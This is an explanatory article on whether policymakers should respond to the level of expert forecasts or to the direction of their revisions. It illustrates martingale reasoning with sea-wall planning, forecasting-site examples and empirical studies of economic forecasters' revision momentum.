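# Should policy respond to the direction of expert forecast revisions or to forecast levels?

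## What is the difference between a forecast's level and its direction?

Experts such as climate scientists, economists and epidemiologists usually update their forecasts of distant outcomes as they gather more evidence. Suppose a government plans sea walls on two similar coasts, and a separate panel of experts forecasts the rise in sea level by 2100 for each. Both panels now forecast 40 cm, but the first panel previously forecast 30 cm and the second 50 cm. Should the government build a higher wall on the first coast?

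### Level, revision and run

The *level* of a forecast is its latest value or probability, which is 40 cm for both panels. A *revision* is the latest forecast minus the previous forecast of the same event. The first panel's revision is +10 cm and the second's is −10 cm. The *direction* is the sign of the revision. A *run* is several successive revisions in the same direction. For example, a panel that moved from 10 cm to 20, then 30, then 40 would have a run of three upward revisions.

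A forecast revision is a change between forecasts of the same event. Wilkinson and Ferro (2026), in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, separate fixed-event sequences, in which every forecast concerns one observation, from rolling-event sequences, in which each forecast concerns a new one. Consensus Economics, a firm that surveys professional forecasters, collects the fixed-event kind. *Analyzing Fixed-event Forecast Revisions* (Franses, Chang and McAleer, 2011) explains that the firm's monthly forecasts of a given year's inflation run from January of the year before to December of the year itself, which gives 24 forecasts of one number and 23 revisions. An economist who predicts inflation for the coming twelve months each January, and who gives 2%, then 3%, then 4%, has revised nothing, because she has forecast three different numbers, and the rise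 is evidence about inflation rather than about her habits as a forecaster.

It is also easy to confuse a rising forecast with a forecast of a rise. Both panels predict that the sea will rise, including the one that has just lowered its figure. And the sea can rise for decades without giving anybody a reason to raise a forecast, provided that the forecast allowed for it. Something close to this happened with an early projection. Satellites have measured a global rise of nearly 9 cm over three decades, as Plaisance (2025) reported in *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, had given 8 cm as the most likely value in 1996, according to heise online's *Climate change*. (The total came out better than its parts: the IPCC had put the contribution of melting ice sheets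 2 cm too low.)

Projections of sea level rise have even fallen while the sea rose. *Evolution of 21st Century Sea Level Rise Projections* (Garner, Weiss and colleagues, 2018) reports that, among studies giving more than one estimate, upper projections ranged from 1.3 to 1.8 m in the 1980s, from 0.6 to 0.9 m in 2007, and from 0.5 to 2.5 m since 2013. These figures come from different teams using different methods, so the comparison is looser than one panel revising its own number, but it does show that forecasts and the sea can move in different directions for a long time.

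### Why one revision should not predict the next

Write $F_t$ for the forecast that a panel publishes at date $t$. If the panel handles its evidence well, then

$$\mathbb{E}[F_{t+1} \mid F_1, \dots, F_t] = F_t .$$

Given all the forecasts so far, the expected value of tomorrow's forecast is today's forecast. Mathematicians call a series with this property a *martingale*. The expected revision is then zero whatever the earlier revisions were, so successive revisions are uncorrelated. The economist William Nordhaus turned this result into a test of forecasters in *Forecasting Efficiency* (1987), the standard reference.

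The property follows from what a good forecast is. The best forecast of an outcome $Y$, in the sense of the average, is the expected value of $Y$ given the evidence $I_t$ that the panel holds at the time. Tomorrow the panel will hold the same evidence plus something new. If it averages over everything it might learn tomorrow, it gets back what it expects today:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid I_{t+1}] \,\big|\, I_t\big] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid I_t] = F_t .$$

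The only requirement on the evidence is that the panel keeps whatever it has already used, so that $I_{t+1}$ contains all of $I_t$. Wilkinson and Ferro prove a version of this for whole probability distributions, in which a forecaster who ignores some of the available evidence can still produce a martingale if she never drops evidence she has used. So a panel that neglects half the literature may publish a worse level than it could have, but its past revisions will still not help predict its next one.

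A small example with two outcomes shows the logic at work. The first panel knows that a survey of the Antarctic ice sheet will finish next year. If the survey finds fast melting, the panel will forecast 60 cm, and if it finds slow melting, 30 cm. The panel gives fast melting a chance of one in three. Its forecast today therefore has to be

$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 60 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 30 = 40 \text{ cm}.$$

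Now some preliminary measurements convince the panel that the two results are equally likely, so the average of the two possible forecasts becomes 45 cm. If the panel keeps publishing 40 cm until the survey is complete, it expects, on average, to raise its forecast by 5 cm. It should publish 45 cm now, because the preliminary measurements are already evidence about 2100 and put the expected rise at 45 cm. The survey will then move the forecast up or down by 15 cm with equal chance, so the expected revision is zero again.

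The same holds for probabilities. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019), Augenblick and Rabin describe someone who watches two tosses of a fair coin and estimates the probability that both will be heads. Her estimate should start at 25%. After the first toss it should be either 50% or 0%, which average 25%. In *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007), Yudkowsky makes the general point that nobody can reasonably plan to become more confident on average, because an unlikely large loss of confidence has to balance any likely small gain.

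A forecast can meet this condition and still be more likely to move one way than the other, which can look like a violation. Before the preliminary measurements, the panel's forecast has a two-in-three chance of falling by 10 cm and a one-in-three chance of rising by 20 cm, so it will probably fall even though the average revision is zero. The main point of *Rational predictions often update predictably* (Lewis, 2023) is that the theory fixes the mean of the future forecast but not the most likely direction of the revision.

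The martingale property also applies only to the forecasts, and the quantity being forecast can still move predictably. *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts* (Foster and Stine, 2021) works through the example of a quantity that drifts back to its normal value, keeping on average a fixed fraction of its deviation from one day to the next. Suppose the fraction is 0.8 and today's deviation is 10. The expected deviation is then 8 tomorrow and 6.4 the day after, and the best forecast for three days from now is $0.8^3 \times 10 = 5.12$. If tomorrow's deviation is 8 as expected, the forecast for that same day will still be $0.8^2 \times 8 = 5.12$, because the earlier forecast already took the fall from 10 to 8 into account.

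If both panels met this standard, the government could ignore their earlier forecasts of 30 and 50. Each earlier forecast was the panel's best summary of older evidence, and its current forecast of 40 already includes that evidence, so both coasts should get the same wall.

### Where direction could still matter

All of that assumes a forecaster who handles evidence well, and there is reason to doubt that real forecasters do. Nordhaus called forecasts weakly efficient when past revisions do not help to predict later revisions or errors. In 50 of his 51 tests on economic and energy forecasts, successive revisions were positively correlated. If sea-level panels behave like that, a panel that has just raised its forecast will on average raise it again. The difference between the two 40 cm forecasts would then matter for a wall. Planners on the first coast, whose forecast rose to 40 cm, should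 expect a higher figure later, while planners on the second, whose forecast fell to 40 cm, should expect a lower one.

A run of revisions in the same direction may also reflect how the forecasters work, which a government might want to know even if it cannot predict the next number. Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984), in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, concluded from some 1,200 forecast adjustments that forecasters absorb news slowly, and that the pattern fits people who dislike large, rapid changes of view. Garner and colleagues found that upper sea-level projections from individual studies generally exceed the IPCC's. They suggest two possible reasons: the studies and the IPCC report different percentiles, or bodies that work by consensus tend towards conservative outcomes. If the second reason is right, an official who sees such a body raise its figure has reason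 to ask whether its members have raised it as much as their evidence supports.

Franses and colleagues treat a published forecast as the sum of a statistical model's output and the expert's intuition, and they show that quite different combinations of the two produce the same correlation between revisions. A positive correlation could come from giving too little weight to today's news, too much to last month's, or both, and someone who sees only the published forecasts cannot tell which.

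Engineers need years to plan and build a sea wall, and the wall stands for decades, during which the panels will revise their forecasts many times. Researchers on climate adaptation have begun to account for this. *Climate learning scenarios for adaptation decision analyses* (2023), a review of the field, observes that standard economic appraisal leaves out what planners will learn later, while newer approaches such as real-option analysis put a value on it. Völz and Hinkel (2023), in *Sea Level Rise Learning Scenarios for Adaptive Decision-Making Based on IPCC AR6*, describe the scenarios these methods need, which show how sea-level forecasts may look from various future dates as well as from today. Nicholls, Lowe and colleagues (2026) point out that coastal authorities must make many decisions on maintenance, upgrades and new defences before science narrows the uncertainty much, and that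 they can err by preparing too much as well as too little. The researchers see many benefits in plans that proceed in steps.

This third consideration is a weaker reason to care about *past* direction than it seems. *The Mathematics of Modeling the Future* (2026) states that the best forecast of any future value of a martingale is its present value. If the forecasts are martingales, the expected figure for each coast is still 40 cm after ten more revisions, just as after one. A longer wait does widen the range of possible figures, perhaps to include 25 cm and 70 cm. A wall that engineers can heighten later is worth more when that range is wide, but this is equally true on both coasts. The difference between +10 and −10 matters only if revisions predict further revisions. In that case the wait matters a good deal, because small revisions in the same direction can add up over the years of planning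 and construction.

### Following the level, following the direction, or correcting the level

A government that follows the latest level plans for 40 cm, whatever the previous forecast was. The argument for this is that the first panel has already counted the evidence that moved its forecast up from 30 cm, so an official who adds a further margin because the figure rose counts that evidence twice. The rule is also hard to manipulate. Officials who respond to direction can often choose the comparison that suits them, because a forecast that is up since the last report may be down since the one before it. The weak point of following the level is the assumption that experts revise their forecasts far enough each time.

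Following the direction means strengthening defences where the forecast is rising and relaxing them where it is falling. This is more reasonable than the martingale argument may make it seem. Levels from different panels can rest on different methods and different definitions of an upper bound, whereas one panel's successive forecasts are comparable if its method has stayed the same. A run of revisions in one direction may also be an early sign that experts are catching up with their evidence, while there are still years left to build defences. As a complete rule, though, following the direction would give more attention to a danger whose probability has risen from 1% to 2% than to one whose probability has fallen from 60% to 50%. It also relies on revisions tending to continue, and Franses and colleagues list some economic forecasts whose revisions tend to reverse, so following the direction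 of those forecasts would tend to move policy the wrong way.

The remaining position starts from the level and adjusts it by the further revision one would expect from the forecasters' past record. The result is a *corrected forecast*. If the record shows no link between one revision and the next, the correction is zero and the government follows the level. If the link is positive, the government plans for somewhat more than 40 cm on the first coast and somewhat less on the second, with a larger adjustment the stronger the link has been. Foster and Stine show how to make a comparable adjustment to a flawed series of probability forecasts without rebuilding the model that produced them.

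Estimating a correction requires a record of past revisions. Economists have thousands of monthly revisions to work with. The IPCC publishes a full assessment only every six or seven years, so a coastal planner has just a handful, made by changing teams of authors using changing models. The planner could borrow a correction from economics, but that would assume climate panels err in the same way and to the same degree. That is a large assumption for a field whose upper projections fell for two decades and then spread out in both directions.

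## Can a rational forecaster keep revising in the same direction?

A good forecaster's expected revision is always zero. Many people infer that good forecasts should move up and down without a visible trend, so a panel that has raised its figure four times in a row must be reasoning badly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and the dangers of AI, expressed this view in a Facebook post that Lewis quotes. He described "watching others slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions" towards opinions that a slightly better reasoner had reached six years earlier, after which the better reasoner's own opinions would follow a random walk.

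Lewis answers that a rational forecast doesn't have to follow a symmetric random walk, in which each step is as likely to go up as down. Its revisions only have to average zero, so it can fall nine days out of ten if it rises on the tenth by nine times the daily drop.

Yudkowsky and Lewis are closer on the mathematics than this suggests. Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* makes Lewis's point. Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, notes that some of Yudkowsky's public comments suggest the stricter view, that a rational forecaster cannot predict the direction of the next revision, but that the original essay does not. The strict wording also appears in technical work. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which tests AI agents for rational updating, describes a rational agent as unable to predict "the direction"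 of its next update, although the formal condition it then states concerns the mean. The remaining dispute is over how often a run of revisions in the same direction comes from bad reasoning and how often from good reasoning about a lopsided question.

### A forecast that falls every day

A commenter on *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?*, an analysis of the forecasting website Metaculus, offered a simple case. Somebody rolls a ten-sided die, numbered 0 to 9, once a day for ten days. A forecaster gives the probability that at least one roll will be a 0. With $n$ rolls left and no 0 so far, the correct answer is

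$$p_n = 1 - 0.9^{\,n}.$$

Suppose one random digit is drawn each day for ten days, and a forecaster gives the probability that at least one 0 will appear in the ten draws. The forecast starts at 65%. As long as no 0 appears, it falls to 61%, 57%, 52%, 47%, 41%, 34%, 27%, 19%, 10% and finally 0%. Each forecast is correct given the digits drawn so far, and every revision is downward. On the first morning, the forecaster can say with 90% confidence that the next day's forecast will be lower.

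She should still not lower today's forecast, because there is one chance in ten that the next roll is a 0 and the forecast jumps to 100%:

$$0.9 \times 61.3\% + 0.1 \times 100\% = 65.1\%.$$

The same balance holds on every later day, with both the likely fall and the unlikely rise getting bigger.

| Rolls left | Forecast | Change if the next roll is not 0 (90%) | Change if it is 0 (10%) | Average change |
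|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65.1% | −3.9 points | +34.9 points | 0 |
| 7 | 52.2% | −5.3 points | +47.8 points | 0 |
| 4 | 34.4% | −7.3 points | +65.6 points | 0 |
| 1 | 10.0% | −10.0 points | +90.0 points | 0 |

Someone who bet on the trend would make about 4 cents on the dollar nine times in ten and lose about 35 cents the tenth time. A forecaster who started at 40% to get ahead of the trend would be wrong, because a 0 turns up in 65 of every 100 such games.

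Real cases are harder to interpret. Between 28 February and 14 March 2022, the forecast probability that Kyiv would fall to Russian forces by April dropped from 69% to 14%. In *Mantic Monday 3/14/22* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), the blogger Scott Alexander pointed out that it had fallen almost every day, and asked whether forecasters were too reluctant to update. He later added a reader's point that the probability of a radioactive iodine-131 atom decaying by 1 April also falls steadily for as long as the atom survives.

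The passage of time explains only part of the fall, though. Suppose forecasters had thought the city equally likely to fall on each day it still held out. Then 69% with 32 days left would have become 48% with 18 days left. The rest of the drop, from 48% to 14%, must have come from news about the war. Another reader of Astral Codex Ten argued that the most important news came in the first week, when it became clear that Ukraine's army would fight and that Russia's had severe logistical problems. This reader compared the forecast to one about whether an iodine atom of unknown isotope will decay. A few days of survival rule out the short-lived isotopes, so the forecast should drop steeply at first and slowly afterwards. The Kyiv forecast fell in something closer to a straight line, which suggests that forecasters were slow to react, though one curve is not enough to be sure.

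### Where lopsided revisions come from

A forecast can have a likely direction even without a deadline. In January 2022 Metaculus gave Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election as president of France. Lewis uses this example to argue that a forecaster who thinks Macron the favourite should also think the next piece of evidence will probably favour him. Good news might raise the forecast to 63%, while bad news, being more surprising, might cut it to 54%. If good news has a two-in-three chance, the mean stays at 60%. If the forecaster could see the result, her forecast would go to 100% with a probability of 60% and to 0% with a probability of 40%, so a rise is again more likely. Forecasts above 50% therefore tend to rise gradually, and those below 50% tend to fall.

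Risk forecasts can break this pattern. Carlsmith gives an example from the researcher Katja Grace. Passengers in a boat think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that any such waterfall is big enough to kill them, so their risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile downriver will tell them so. There is an 80% chance that they will see no sign and raise their estimate to 10%, and a 20% chance that they will see it and drop to zero. So they expect to become more worried about dying, even though they consider it unlikely throughout. Similarly, when a person plans a car trip, her risk of an accident today rises as the departure gets nearer without a cancellation, then falls as she drives.

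Carlsmith adds that a rational forecaster should never think there is more than a one-in-$x$ chance that her probability will grow to $x$ times its present value. If she is at 1%, the chance that she ever reaches 10% can be at most 10%, because otherwise those cases alone would bring the average of her possible future estimates above 1%. This limit is more useful to a policymaker than any rule about direction. Experts whose estimates of various dangers start at 1% and regularly climb to 10% are starting too low, even if each step looks reasonable.

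Forecasts of quantities can also have a likely direction when the possible outcomes have a long tail on one side. Lewis's example is the future market value of a young start-up, which will probably come to nothing but might become enormous. Suppose that each year the forecast has five chances in six of falling by a fifth and one chance in six of doubling. The mean does not change, since

$$\tfrac{5}{6} \times 0.8 + \tfrac{1}{6} \times 2 = 1.$$

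A forecast of \$100 million would then have a 40% chance of falling five years in a row, to \$33 million. Sea level forecasts could behave the same way if much of the expected rise on some coast came from a small chance that an ice sheet collapses. A competent panel would probably trim its forecast in each report that brought no sign of collapse, and raise it sharply if one did. A government that saw three cuts and relaxed its defences in anticipation of a fourth would be ignoring the possible collapse that the defences are meant to protect against.

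### Why a run looks inevitable afterwards

A run of revisions in the same direction can look predictable in hindsight even if nobody could have predicted it. Suppose regulators expect a new vaccine to prevent 50% of cases, and give this expectation as much weight as one trial. The vaccine prevents 90%, and five trials each find 90%. The regulators average their starting figure with the trial results so far, so their estimate rises from 50% to 70%, 77%, 80%, 82% and 83%. To anyone who now knows that the answer was 90%, all five revisions look too small. But after the first trial the regulators' best guess for the next one was 70%, and they had no reason to expect a higher result rather than a lower one.

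Bayesian Spectacles' *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result* illustrates the general rule with two rival hypotheses that start at 50% each. On average, the data in the example raise a hypothesis's probability to 60% if it is true and lower it to 40% if it is false, so its expected probability before the data arrive is still 50%. Forecasts do drift towards the truth, but only somebody who already knows the truth can tell in which direction. Hindsight therefore distorts the lessons people take from past disasters. An official who looks back at the forecasts of a disaster will find that they rose, since they started below 100%. She would have to look at possible disasters that didn't happen to find forecasts that fell.

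The same effect can appear in large datasets. Economists often find that professional forecasters' errors are predictable from their revisions, and interpret this as irrationality. Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2024), in *Learning about the Long Run*, show that forecasters who update correctly, but have to learn how the economy works as they go, would produce the same patterns. They show this for professional forecasts of interest rates and for the US Congressional Budget Office's forecasts of growth. A sample covering decades may contain hundreds of revisions but only one or two slow changes in the economy that all the forecasters were learning about, in which case the pattern in the revisions reflects that learning and might not recur.

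### Runs that come from chance

Some runs mean nothing at all. If revisions are independent and equally likely to go up or down, five of them all go the same way with probability

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = \tfrac{1}{16}.$$

Suppose each revision is equally likely to be up or down, regardless of earlier revisions. An analyst who follows 16 forecasts, each revised five times, then has a 64% chance of seeing at least one that is always revised in the same direction. Among 100 such forecasts, she should expect about six. A monthly forecast of a year's inflation with 23 revisions has a slightly better than even chance of containing five or more consecutive revisions in the same direction.

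People also notice striking forecast paths more than ordinary ones. In the post about Kyiv, Alexander listed six forecasts about the war and its consequences. The probability of a third world war before 2050 had gone from 20% to 21%, and the probability that at least three of six big Ukrainian cities would fall by June had gone from 71% to 70%. He picked out the two forecasts that had moved by more than 40 points. That was reasonable for a blogger looking for something interesting, but it means his puzzle began with the most striking path on the list. News reports select in a similar way, because a fifth upward revision in a row is more newsworthy than a forecast that went up, down and up again.

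### Testing many forecasts at once

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2021) turned the martingale property into a test that allows for lopsided revisions. They define *movement* as the sum of the squared changes in a probability $p$, and *uncertainty* as $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is 50% and zero when $p$ is 0% or 100%. A rational forecaster's expected movement equals the expected fall in her uncertainty, whatever kind of evidence she receives.

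The proof takes one line of algebra. For a step from $p$ to $p'$,

$$(p'-p)^2 - \big[p(1-p) - p'(1-p')\big] = (2p-1)(p-p').$$

The forecaster knows $p$ before the step, and the expected value of $p'$ is $p$, so the right-hand side is zero on average. In the die forecast, for example, the expected movement and the expected fall in uncertainty on the first day are both 0.0135.

Suppose a forecast rises from 50% to 100% in five equal steps. Each step is 0.1, so total movement is $5 \times 0.1^2 = 0.05$, while the uncertainty removed is 0.25. The forecast has moved only a fifth as much as a rational forecast moves on average. A perfect forecaster can easily produce this path, even though it looks like strong evidence of sluggishness. Augenblick and Rabin use the example of a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe first. Suppose the election is five weeks away, and the chance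 of a gaffe is 1/6 in the first week, then 1/7, 1/8, 1/9 and 1/10. His chance of winning starts at 50% and rises by ten points for every week without a gaffe. Half the time he wins, and total movement is 0.05. The other half of the time he makes a gaffe, the forecast falls to zero, and movement averages 0.45. The average over both cases is 0.25, which equals the uncertainty removed.

A single smooth path therefore proves nothing, and Augenblick and Rabin show that no amount of smoothness in one path could. The crashes have to turn up somewhere, though. If a forecaster has hundreds of smooth paths to certainty and hardly any crashes, her average movement falls short and she is underreacting. Suppose, for example, that her evidence justifies moving from 50% to either 90% or 10%, and that she moves only to 70% or 30% before the outcome is known. Average movement is then

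$$0.2^2 + 0.9 \times 0.3^2 + 0.1 \times 0.7^2 = 0.17,$$

against 0.25 for a forecaster who goes all the way to 90% or 10%. The number of cases matters a great deal. With 200 independent questions that start at 50%, a rational forecaster's total movement averages 50 and has at least a 95% chance of lying between 14.6 and 85.4. If all 200 followed the smooth five-step path, the total would be 10, which is too low. With 20 questions, Augenblick and Rabin's formula gives no lower limit at all. (These bounds cover the worst case, and their main test, which averages over single steps, needs less data.)

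When they applied the test, they found too much movement rather than too little. On nearly 300 geopolitical questions from 2011 to 2014, the forecasts of more than 3,000 people moved on average 20% more than the fall in their uncertainty warranted. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair came out close to the rational benchmark. Brown and Chan (2025), in *How Much Can I Make?*, ran the test on a survey of Americans' wage expectations and found movement more than five times the reduction in uncertainty. Random noise in reported beliefs also adds movement, but by both studies' calculations it would have to be implausibly large to explain the result. So individuals seem at least as prone to revising too much as too little. A group's average could still move too slowly when its members move too much, so a run of revisions in the same direction in a panel's published figure doesn't show that its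 individual members are slow to revise.

The test can't be applied to sea wall decisions when a panel publishes only a central figure. For a forecast of a quantity, the variance of the forecaster's distribution takes the place of $p(1-p)$, and nobody can calculate that variance from the central figure alone. Augenblick and Rabin prove that without some such information about scale, any sequence of figures can be highly likely for some rational forecaster. If a panel raises its forecast from 10 cm to 20, 30 and then 40, those four numbers alone can't show that it was irrational.

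### One run as evidence

It does not follow that an observer should ignore a run. One reader who replied to Lewis accepted his mathematics and pointed out that a run is still more likely from a sluggish forecaster than from a rational one. What matters is the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the run if the forecaster is sluggish divided by its probability if she is rational. The reader guessed about 2 to 1 for typical questions on Metaculus, and admitted that the number was made up. (The analysis of Metaculus mentioned above found at most slight momentum in the site's larger questions.)

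The ratio depends heavily on the kind of question. If a sluggish forecaster's next revision has a 70% chance of going the same way as her last, she produces a run of five with probability $0.7^4 = 24\%$. A rational forecaster with symmetric revisions does so with probability 6.25%, so the run favours sluggishness by nearly 4 to 1. An observer who began at even odds should then be 79% confident that the forecaster is sluggish. With the ten-sided die, a perfect forecaster has a 59% chance of five straight falls, and since no probability exceeds 100%, the ratio cannot be more than 1.7 to 1. If the observer heard about the run only because somebody searched 100 forecasts to find one, the ratio is close to 1 to 1, because such a search almost always succeeds. The number of runs found would still be evidence, since 100 sluggish forecasters would produce about 24 and 100 rational ones about six.

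Her starting odds matter as well, and the experts differ on them. The reader thought sluggish updating was common. Lewis guesses that less able forecasters tend instead to be overconfident and react too much to recent news. Both could be right about different kinds of news. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. A run that follows one dramatic event is then better evidence of sluggishness than a run that accompanies a series of minor news items.

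Knowing that a forecaster updates too slowly does not tell an observer where her revisions will end. A reply to *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* describes someone who moves a little towards a belief each time another person adopts it. If those small moves already add up to too much, jumping to the apparent end of the trend would take her further from the truth. Lewis suggests checking a forecaster's record over many questions. Events she puts at 80% should happen about 80% of the time, whether that is her first forecast or her last. If her first forecasts meet this standard but her later ones are too cautious, she is probably updating on news too slowly, and the size of the shortfall gives an initial estimate of how much to correct.

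## Do economic forecasters' revisions predict their next revisions?

A long record of revisions can show that a forecaster is slow to update, which a single run of revisions in the same direction cannot. Some of the longest records are of economic forecasts. The US Survey of Professional Forecasters, now run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, has collected forecasts of inflation, growth and unemployment every quarter since 1968. Consensus Economics has collected them monthly since 1989. Researchers who study these records mostly find that when the average forecast has just risen, it tends to rise again. They disagree about how steady this tendency is, and some think that for US inflation it disappears outside a few turbulent years.

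### Nordhaus's test

Write $r_t = F_t - F_{t-1}$ for the revision that forecasters make at date $t$. Nordhaus's test of weak efficiency, the condition that past revisions do not help to predict later ones, fits a straight line to pairs of successive revisions:

$$r_t = \alpha + \lambda\, r_{t-1} + u_t .$$

Here $\alpha$ is a constant, $u_t$ is the news that arrives between the two dates, and $\lambda$ is the share of the last revision that forecasters repeat, on average, in the next one. If forecasters are weakly efficient, both $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are zero. If $\lambda$ is 0.5 and they raise an inflation forecast by 0.4 percentage points, they will on average raise it by another 0.2 points next time. A negative $\lambda$ means they tend to reverse part of their last revision.

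Nordhaus used successive forecasts of one event because they can give a more powerful test than the usual series of forecasts of different events. Bakhshi, Kapetanios and Yates (2003) explain the problem with the usual data in *Rational expectations and fixed-event forecasts*. Suppose that every month a forecaster predicts inflation over the next twelve months. A surprise jump in the oil price in June will push many of her earlier forecasts off in the same direction, so her errors will look systematic even if she reasoned perfectly. Her revisions to a forecast of one event avoid this problem because the June surprise affects only her June revision.

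Efficient forecasters would have produced a negative $\lambda$ about half the time, so luck is not a plausible explanation for the 50 positive results in Nordhaus's 51 tests. But the tests are not 51 separate pieces of evidence, because the forecasters were all watching related events and one large shock could have moved many of the forecasts at once. Forecasters who revise slowly can also still be partly rational. Nordhaus and Durlauf found "marked and significant elements of statistical rationality" in the major forecasters they studied.

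### Measuring how much news forecasters use

A positive $\lambda$ shows that forecasters leave something out, and the next step is to work out how much. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, which appeared in the *American Economic Review* in 2015, compared each forecast's eventual error with the revision that produced the forecast:

$$Y - F_t = c + \beta\,(F_t - F_{t-1}) + \varepsilon_t .$$

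Suppose that forecasters expected inflation of 2%, and that the evidence now justifies 3%. They move only 40% of the way, to 2.4%. The revision is 0.4 points and the gap they have left is 0.6, so the gap is 1.5 times the revision. In general, if forecasters move a fraction $G$ of the way to the forecast that the evidence justifies, the revision is $G$ times the full distance and the remaining gap is $1-G$ times that distance. Later news will add to the error or reduce it, but on average it cancels out, which leaves

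$$\beta = \frac{1-G}{G}, \qquad G = \frac{1}{1+\beta}.$$

If forecasters use all the news, $G$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0. The formula holds whether a share $G$ of forecasters update fully each quarter while the rest don't update, or all of them update every quarter but give new information a weight of only $G$.

Coibion and Gorodnichenko estimated $\beta$ at 1.23 for US inflation from 1969 to 2010, using the survey's average forecast for the current quarter and the next three. That makes $G$ about 0.45, so forecasters put slightly less than half the proper weight on new information. If instead they update only occasionally, the estimate implies that they do so every six to seven months on average. When the average forecast rises from 2% to 2.4%, inflation should turn out to be about 2.9% on average. But the standard error is 0.50, and a range of two standard errors either side of the estimate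 puts $G$ between about 0.3 and 0.8.

The two regressions measure the same thing. Once the outcome is known, the forecast equals it, so the error in today's forecast is the sum of all the revisions still to come, as Bakhshi and colleagues point out. If each revision is on average $\lambda$ times the one before, those later revisions add up to

$$\lambda + \lambda^2 + \lambda^3 + \dots = \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}$$

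times the latest revision. Putting $\lambda = 1-G$ gives Coibion and Gorodnichenko's formula. A $\lambda$ of 0.5 therefore corresponds to a $\beta$ of 1: a forecast that has just risen by 0.4 points can be expected to rise by 0.2, then 0.1, and so on, until it has risen by another 0.4.

Forecast errors may be predictable for many other reasons, and a researcher who tries enough variables will eventually find one that seems to work. Coibion and Gorodnichenko therefore picked four that earlier studies had found to predict inflation errors: recent inflation, interest rates, changes in the oil price and unemployment. All four also predicted errors in their data, but only unemployment still did once they added the latest revision to the regression. Much of the predictability that had looked like several separate mistakes therefore probably came from forecasters being slow to update. They found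 similar patterns among academics, commercial banks, other businesses and consumers, and in expectations inferred from financial markets.

### Growth forecasts in 36 countries

Evidence on inflation forecasts in one country may not generalize. In *Information Rigidities*, Dovern, Fritsche and colleagues (2014) collected more than 188,000 individual forecasts of economic growth in 36 countries, made between 1989 and 2010. They ran Nordhaus's regression on revisions over three months, because some forecasters update only quarterly. For the average forecast, $\lambda$ was about 0.5 in both rich and emerging economies. If the average growth forecast for a country falls by 0.4 points over one quarter, we should therefore expect it to fall by about another 0.2 points over the next.

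The country estimates vary a good deal around that figure. A few, including India's, are negative, which suggests that forecasters there revised too far and then backtracked. The estimates also vary with the time of year. In rich countries, $\lambda$ reached about 0.94 for forecasts made in December about the following year, although the estimate is imprecise. It excludes forecasts made in December 2008, just after the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. Including them raises $\lambda$ above 1, which is inconsistent with theories of slow updating because each revision would then be larger than the one before. Dovern and colleagues interpret this as an extreme case of a general pattern in which revisions become more predictable during recessions.

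Individual forecasters' revisions were less predictable than the average's, with a $\lambda$ of about 0.2. Researchers disagree about the sign for individuals. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2018), in *Over-reaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, found that individuals typically overreact to news, while Fuhrer found that they clearly underreact. The average can move slowly in either case. A policymaker who relies on a consensus forecast should therefore look at that forecast's own record, since its members' records could show the opposite pattern.

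### Federal Reserve policymakers and stock analysts

The members of the Federal Open Market Committee, who set US interest rates, have published their economic projections several times a year since 2007. In December 2012 the committee used its unemployment projections to guide the public on how long it would keep interest rates low. Arai (2014), in *Evaluating the Efficiency of the FOMC's New Economic Projections*, tested whether one revision predicted the next in projections for 2009 to 2014. The revisions for inflation and growth mostly passed this test of efficiency, but those for unemployment failed badly for 2009, 2010 and 2011. The correlation between one unemployment revision and the next was 0.53 for 2010 and 0.48 for 2011. The committee revised its projection of unemployment at the end of 2009 eight times, always upwards. If each revision had been equally likely to go up or down,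 the chance of that would have been 1 in 256.

These three years all belong to one financial crisis, and the committee made only 8 to 12 revisions for each of them. Unforeseeable increases in unemployment probably don't explain the committee's correlations, because the Survey of Professional Forecasters covered the same crisis, and the correlations in its unemployment forecasts for 2010 and 2011 were 0.00 and −0.03. Arai notes that the committee should have done at least as well, because its members also see staff forecasts that are generally more accurate than the survey. A correlation between successive revisions can therefore depend on who is forecasting as well as on what they forecast.

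Errors in forecasts of corporate earnings are typically predictable too, according to *Fixed Models in a Changing World*, an essay on economic modelling. Finance researchers have also reported that after an analyst revises a forecast, the company's share price tends to keep drifting in the direction of the revision. The drift is evidence that investors are slow to use what analysts publish. It is only indirect evidence about the analysts, since investors could be slow to act even on revisions that fully reflected the new information.

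### Fund managers who passed the test

Bakhshi and colleagues, then at the Bank of England, studied a survey in which the investment bank Merrill Lynch asked about 70 fund managers to forecast UK inflation. The managers forecast inflation for a given December every month for up to two years beforehand, and the survey covered seven Decembers, from 1994 to 2000. The forecasts were generally too high in all but one of these years, but the revisions showed no momentum. Pooling all seven Decembers, Bakhshi and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ at −0.06 for the previous month's revision and −0.13 for the revision before that, each with a standard error of 0.13.

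That standard error depends on an adjustment that other researchers could easily overlook. When the pound falls in March, fund managers raise their inflation forecasts for both this December and next December that month. Both revisions reflect the same news, so counting them as independent overstates the evidence. Without the adjustment, Bakhshi and colleagues would have rejected the hypothesis that the managers were unbiased and efficient. With it, results at least as far from the hypothesis as theirs would occur about 17% of the time if the hypothesis were true.

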